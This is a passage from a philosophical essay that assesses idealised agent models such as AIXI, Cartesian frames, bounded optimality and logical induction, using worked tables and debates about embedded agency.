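Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. The definition does not require the best program to perceive, learn or choose anything. If the gliders never reach one corner of the grid, the best program for preserving a heart might be a motionless block in that corner. The agent's boundary may also blur or vanish after the first step, and $\pi_t$ can even stand for the entire world. Orseau and Ring concede that they know very little about $\rho$, which for a real agent means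 the universe. They also concede that hiding the cycle of action and observation, on which all the results about AIXI's learning depended, makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. I think this objection is more damaging than the one about a designer who stands outside the world for one moment. That designer is at least a familiar idea, whereas a theory that does not distinguish a mind from a well-placed block leaves out the intelligence it is meant to explain.

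### Boundaries drawn inside a world

A middle course is to keep the division between agent and environment but treat it as a way of describing a world that contains both. Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author, developed this idea as the theory of Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame has a set of possible agents, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the complete world resulting from each pair. It can be written as a table. Here the agent is the controller of a boat's motor, and the environment is the weather.

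| | Wind | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Motor on, windy | Motor on, calm |
| Always off | Motor off, windy | Motor off, calm |
| On only if calm | Motor off, windy | Motor on, calm |
| On only if windy | Motor on, windy | Motor off, calm |

The controller controls the motor because one row guarantees that the motor is on and another guarantees that it is off. It observes the wind because, for any two rows, some row matches the first in windy worlds and the second in calm worlds. If the table had only its first two rows, the controller would not observe the wind. Control and observation are therefore properties of the table, so there is no need to assume special channels for them.

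No agent can both control and observe the same thing. If the controller could observe the motor in this sense, some row would have to act like "always off" in worlds where the motor is on and like "always on" in worlds where it is off. Such a row would contradict itself, as the published map did.

Each entry in the table is a whole world, and the controller is a physical part of it. A lightning strike that destroys the controller is another column. All four rows in that column lead to the same world, where the controller is burnt out and the boat is motionless. A description can therefore separate an agent from its environment without making the agent indestructible. One person can also draw the boundary around the controller alone and another around the controller and the sailor who programs it, and both tables can be correct.

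A frame can be used to test whether a given boundary is accurate, because every row must be able to occur with every column. A chess program in a locked room passes, since any strategy it plays can meet any strategy its opponent plays. A robot facing an exact copy of itself fails if the copy is in the columns, because half the entries would be worlds in which two identical programs, given identical inputs, do different things. A frame does not specify what the agent should believe or do, and somebody has to know the possible worlds before drawing it up.

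## What a model that no agent fits can still tell us

An embedded agent has no private work tape to keep its policy safe, and no ready-made function from its actions to their results. Even if AIXI therefore cannot model an embedded agent, researchers might have good reasons to keep using it. People use idealised agents to describe real agents, to predict what they will do, to set a standard for them, and to show by contrast what a theory of real agents lacks. A model that fails for one of these purposes can still be good for another.

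### Describing agents and predicting them

An impractical model describes real things roughly, whereas an impossible model can't describe a whole agent even roughly. An impossible model may still be useful for questions that the conflicting assumption barely affects. A reader of Demski and Garrabrant's online essay *Embedded World-Models* gives the example of a system that plans mail-truck routes overnight for drivers to follow in the morning. The reader concludes that solving a problem from outside is the general case of intelligence, and that solving it while acting is a special case.

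The planner is part of the world, but this hardly matters if the depot has 20 trucks in a city of 100,000 vehicles, because traffic will be much the same whatever routes it picks. If half the vehicles in the city used the same planner, it might send them all down an empty road and congest it. The error in treating the planner as an outsider grows with its share of the traffic. The example shows that a dualistic model can describe some embedded agents for some purposes, but the reader claims it shows more than that.

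AIXI's definition is consistent, so it also makes definite predictions, but not about anything that depends on a limit it leaves out. For example, AIXI's environment waits for the agent's next action, so the model doesn't predict how long an agent will think.

A model that takes into account the disadvantage of spending time thinking can make such predictions. Russek and co-authors measured how long people thought before moving in more than 12 million online chess games. Players took longer in positions where further calculation was more useful, and this relationship was stronger among better players. A simple model based on the actual disadvantage of using up time in online chess reproduced the general pattern. This does not show that players divide their time in the best possible way, but it is a success for an idealised model, and it came from including the time spent thinking, which AIXI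 ignores.

### Setting a standard and providing a contrast

An unattainable standard can still be useful. A teacher can rank pupils by marking their exams against a perfect set of answers that no pupil will ever write. Similarly, AIXI is the top of the scale in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's ranking of agents misleads only if it measures the wrong abilities. It averages an agent's performance over many environments, and none of them can damage the agent's program. A robot that is good at protecting its own circuits therefore gets no higher score for this skill, although the skill may decide whether it survives in the world. The ranking still measures how well agents learn and plan when nothing can damage their programs.

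AIXI can provide a contrast even if no embedded agent could implement it. Demski and Garrabrant say they set it up as "a bit of a foil" and also find it inspiring. They feel they really understand how Alexei, the video-game player, works, and they want to understand Emmy, the embedded agent, equally well. For this purpose, AIXI only has to be clear enough to show which of its assumptions Emmy breaks.

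Comparing an agent with an ideal can draw attention only to what the ideal contains. AIXI has a function from actions to results, so the comparison shows that Emmy needs something to replace it, but not how to supply the replacement. The comparison reveals little about how an agent might come to have goals of its own, because AIXI's reward arrives as a number from outside.

### The theorist and the programmer

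Demski and Garrabrant defend their interest in AIXI with a story about a computer science theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody would run the theorist's model, because it needs far too much computation. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people would want to run, so nobody has to run the model itself. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, and add that the answers they want about embedded agents don't have to be runnable either.

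No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but the bound on its losses holds for any mixture of predictors. Someone who combines the forecasts of ten weather forecasters, giving them equal weight at the start, will lose at most $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, to the best of them. Demski and Garrabrant describe the hypotheses in such a mixture as experts that the predictor learns to trust. On this reading, AIXI has to assume only that the rival methods of prediction are computable, not that the world is, and it can match any of them over time.

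Orseau and Ring say that none of the work from Solomonoff to Legg is a practical theory of AI, because it ignores the constraints of the real world. They want an equation whose solution could run on a computer.

Demski and Garrabrant also argue that the theorist's defence has a limit, because the feature that makes a model hard to run sometimes also makes it too unlike what it should explain. AIXI succeeds by Bayesian updating over a class of hypotheses that contains the truth, so we can use it to study the part of a real agent's work that approximates such updating. But they argue that embedded agents must also solve problems that are "different in kind".

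For example, a robot learning to recognise a face from a series of blurred pictures may be doing something close to AIXI's updating, and better updating will help it. But to decide whether to let a technician rewrite its program, the robot needs a way to compare what its present program and the new one would do. AIXI doesn't offer even a rough version of that comparison, because its planning assumes that AIXI will make every later choice.

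### Whether the ideal teaches only what nobody can build

The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, argues that even the theorist expects too much. The post, from November 2018, began as a comment under *Embedded World-Models*, and it can be set out in five steps:

1. Let $S$ be the set of strategies that agents can carry out in practice.
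2. Let $R$ be the rule "find the best strategy in $S$, given your observations, and follow it". Many theories soften this to an average weighted by past performance.
3. $R$ can compete with every strategy in $S$, because it has access to all of them.
4. $R$ is usually not in $S$. In Solomonoff's theory, $S$ contains only computable methods, but searching through all of them is uncomputable.
5. Any agent that somebody builds is a single member of $S$. Whatever good reasoning the designer puts into it is already inside that member, so the theory of $R$ adds only what no designer could put in.

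Suppose averaging several models and preferring simple ones are both good ideas. A computer that does these things is running one of the many programs that Solomonoff's predictor averages over, so Solomonoff's theory describes only the extra benefit of averaging over all programs, which no computer can do. nostalgebraist compares saying that good programs approximate the ideal to saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult all possible chess players and weight their moves by past performance". The player's moves may resemble the rule's, but the player isn't consulting anyone. On this view, Demski and Garrabrant should not hope for a theory that does for embedded agents what Bayesian theory does for dualistic ones, because such theories get their content from being a level above the agents they are used to judge.

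One reader replied that this was like saying we need aeroplanes and not fluid dynamics. An engineer can start from an ideal and add assumptions until the problem becomes manageable. The reader's example is a depth camera whose software must estimate the camera's motion. Solving this problem exactly is very hard, but a method that needs little computation works if the differences between two scans come mostly from simple geometric transformations. If the software goes wrong, the engineer knows which assumption to suspect first.

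This is a good defence of idealisation, but the engineer in the example has a method that takes little calculation and knows when it works. For a program that has to run on a real machine, AIXI's definition provides neither such a method nor the conditions under which one would work.

The same reader accused nostalgebraist of confusing what a program does with how it does it, saying that people who call one program an approximation of another usually mean only that their outputs are similar. In reply, nostalgebraist said that the argument was about that distinction. An ideal of behaviour can't explain why one program comes close to it and another doesn't.

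Another reader defended the ideal with the example of chess. No program can search to the end of the game, but one that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning is fast and plays well. The ideal of a full search seems to have led to a useful program.

nostalgebraist replied that one can usually describe the same ideal in several ways, each of which leads to a different series of approximations, and used series for π as an illustration. For example, the series $4 - \frac{4}{3} + \frac{4}{5} - \cdots$ and $3 + \frac{4}{2\cdot3\cdot4} - \frac{4}{4\cdot5\cdot6} + \cdots$ both approach π. After ten terms, the first gives 3.0418 and the second 3.1418, so the first is off by about a tenth and the second by less than a thousandth. Both are shortened versions of the same ideal, so that fact can't explain why one is so much better.

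This seems right, and Hutter's own work supports it. He rejected one way of cutting AIXI down before he settled on AIXItl, and he could judge which was better only from facts about the two methods. But the fifth step is too strong, because the theorem about mixtures of forecasters applies to ten forecasters as well as to infinitely many, and a programmer can use it. nostalgebraist could answer that the programmer might have learned the theorem from the case of ten forecasters without ever hearing of Solomonoff. The ideal was not needed in this case, although it may have led researchers to look for the theorem.

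Reflective AIXI is an exception to the fourth step because its $R$ can be in $S$. But this theory can explain only why an agent with a reflective oracle is well designed, not why a robot that runs on a battery and an ordinary chip is.

### Whether nearer to the ideal is better

Becoming more like an ideal may not improve an agent, although many uses of an ideal as a standard assume that it does. One reason for doubt is the theorem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that if the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, the best outcome still available will, in general, require departing from the others too.

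A factory with no competitors illustrates the theorem. It charges too much and produces too little, but it also pollutes a river. In an ideal economy it would have competitors and would pay for the pollution. If nobody can charge it for polluting, bringing in competitors will increase output and therefore pollution, and the town may be worse off.

A small calculation shows when this happens. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how far an agent falls short of the ideal in two respects, and suppose its total loss is

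$$a^2 + b^2 - ab.$$

The loss is 0 when $a$ and $b$ are both 0 and positive otherwise, so the ideal is the best state. Suppose $a$ is stuck at 1. If $b$ is also 1, the loss is 1. Reducing $b$ to 1/2 lowers the loss to 0.75, but reducing $b$ to 0 raises the loss back to 1, because the last term makes the two faults partly cancel. Without that term, reducing $b$ would always help. So whether an agent should imitate the ideal in one respect depends on how a fault in that respect interacts with the faults the agent can't remove.

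An example in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, shows the same thing for an agent whose thinking takes time. The agent can choose its action with one of three rules. Better rules take longer, and the agent has to act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. If the rule hasn't finished by then, the agent gets nothing. A rule's expected reward is its quality multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time.

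| Rule | Quality of its choice | Time needed | Expected reward | Expected reward on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

A perfectly rational agent would choose well and choose instantly. An agent that switches from the medium rule to the slow one gets closer to that ideal in the quality of its choices, but its expected reward falls from 0.25 to 0.21 because it can't also choose instantly. Running several of the three rules in turn never gives an expected reward above 0.25. This second-best problem comes from the machine's limited speed, and on a machine more than 1.2 times as fast, the slow rule becomes better than the medium one.

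The agent that searches for proofs in the five-and-ten problem has a version of the fault that is harder to fix. It takes the 10-dollar bill if it stops searching early, but if it searches for long enough, it finds a spurious proof and takes the 5. More reasoning therefore makes its choice worse, and a faster computer would only let it find that proof sooner.

### When approximation pays

The philosopher Julia Staffel asks in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) why people should try to get closer to perfect rationality if they can't reach it. She concentrates on degrees of belief, which an ideal thinker keeps consistent with the laws of probability. Her answer, developed partly with Glauber De Bona, is that consistency has benefits that come in degrees, and that thinkers can get more of them by reducing inconsistency in the right way.

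Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.9 to rain tomorrow and 0.3 to no rain. These should add up to 1, not 1.2. If she treats them as fair prices, she will pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 30 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. She then spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. One can also measure how wrong her beliefs are by taking the difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the belief turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, then squaring the differences and adding them.

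| Belief in rain, belief in no rain | Certain loss | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.30 | 20 cents | 0.100 | 1.300 |
| 0.85, 0.25 | 10 cents | 0.085 | 1.285 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0 | 0.080 | 1.280 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Going down the first three rows, she moves straight towards the nearest consistent pair of beliefs. Her certain loss and her error both shrink along the way, whether or not it rains, so she benefits even before her beliefs are fully consistent. The last row is just as consistent as the third, but if she jumps there and it rains, her error is five times what it was at the start. The benefit therefore depends on how she changes her beliefs as well as on how consistent they become.

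It also depends on her being able to change both beliefs. Suppose she can't lower her 0.9 for rain, even though the real chance is 0.7. Her 0.3 for no rain is then exactly right. Lowering it to 0.1 would make her beliefs consistent and protect her from the certain loss, but it would also make an accurate belief inaccurate. This is the second-best problem again, because she has to weigh one benefit of consistency, protection from certain loss, against another, accuracy.

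Staffel's account works because the ideal is consistent, there is a measure of distance from it, and someone has shown that the benefits increase along a particular path toward it. Some parts of an embedded agent's reasoning meet these conditions, such as the probabilities a robot assigns to the contents of three boxes. Nobody has a similar measure of how close an agent's action counterfactuals are to the right ones, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma it isn't settled which ones are right.

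### Starting from the machine

If closeness to a perfect agent is an unreliable guide, one could define a standard that includes the agent's limits from the beginning. Russell and Subramanian do this with bounded optimality. They begin with perfect rationality, which belongs to the agent function, a rule from series of percepts to actions, that has the highest value:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E}),$$

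where $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each, and $V$ is the expected value of what happens. The trouble is that the maximum covers every function, including those that no machine can produce in time. They replace it with a maximum over programs:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $M$ is a particular machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that it can run. A bounded-optimal agent is one that runs $l_{\text{opt}}$.

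Chess with a clock shows the difference between a computable program and a feasible one. A program that searches to the end of the game is computable, because it would eventually find a perfect move, but it isn't feasible, because it would take perhaps $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time at the start of the game. On a computer with 8 megabytes of memory there are $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ possible programs. At least one of them has the best expected results against a given set of opponents under tournament rules. By definition the computer can run that program, although nobody knows which one it is.

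This standard can also define "nearly good enough" exactly. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it do at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. For the three rules in the table, they construct a program that prepares for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes the slow rule after 2.75 seconds, and at every moment it has an answer at least as good as the best sequence of rules would have on the original machine.

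Bounded optimality drops the assumption that thinking uses no resources but keeps many of AIXI's other assumptions. Its agent still receives percepts and returns actions, and nothing in the environment can alter the machine $M$. An outside designer has to know the probabilities of the environments and the value of each outcome, and finding the best program is assumed to use no resources. Russell and Subramanian prove their results only for simple agents and expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve when there are more programs to choose from. The objection that no one can build the ideal doesn't apply to the agent, since $l_{\text{opt}}$ is in the set of practical strategies, but it does apply to the designer, who has to search through all the programs. Orseau and Ring's definition, which puts the machine inside the world, has the same kind of designer.

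### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

A Bayesian agent that assigns probability 1 to every logical truth is never uncertain about the result of a calculation. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard, called logical induction, for reasoners that can be uncertain about such results. They imagine a market where programs trade shares in mathematical sentences and must decide reasonably quickly what to buy and sell. A share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. Each day, a separate program proves a few more sentences. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

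Some sentences state that a particular digit of π, far beyond any that people have calculated, is a 7. Each is either true or false, but as far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. If the reasoner kept pricing such sentences at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share in each. The trader would have to pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and so would make an average profit of 20 cents a share. To stop the trader from making money for ever, the reasoner has to move its price towards 10 cents, where it can stay until a proof arrives. The reasoner thus has sensible probabilities for facts that it could in principle work out.

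A reasoner can also meet the standard on sentences about its own prices. Take the sentence "On day $n$, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and worth buying, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and worth selling. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents. Traders can't exploit the tiny differences that remain, because the rules let their purchases change only gradually with the price. A reflective oracle resolves the same kind of paradox by randomising, but an ordinary program can meet the standard of logical induction.

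That program is extremely slow, and its guarantees cover only the long run, so its prices on any particular day may be very bad. nostalgebraist cites it as another case of the pattern in the objection, because it has to run more slowly than the traders it outperforms. The program also provides only beliefs, so an agent that used them to choose between the 5-dollar and the 10-dollar bill would still need a way to say what would happen if it took the bill it was going to leave.

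### Limits as part of being an agent

The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues for starting from bounded agency instead of defining an unlimited agent and then taking some of its powers away. One reason to do so is that much of what agents do makes sense only because they have limits. A commuter decides in the evening which train to catch, writes down the time and follows a habit on the way to the station, because she can't reconsider everything at every moment and might forget what she decided. AIXI plans afresh in every cycle and remembers everything, so it has no use for notes, habits or plans made in advance. Reducing its computing power would make its calculations worse without adding any of these. Someone would have to add them, and AIXI's equation doesn't specify how.

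A theory that starts this way still has to idealise. A commuter has limited memory and attention, gets hungry and has a bad knee, and a theory that included every limit would apply only to her. The theorist has to choose which limits to include and usually has to describe them more neatly than they occur, as Russell and Subramanian do when they give each rule an exact running time. The theorist also has to say what it means for the commuter to use her limited powers well, which brings back the question of what would have happened if she had used them differently.
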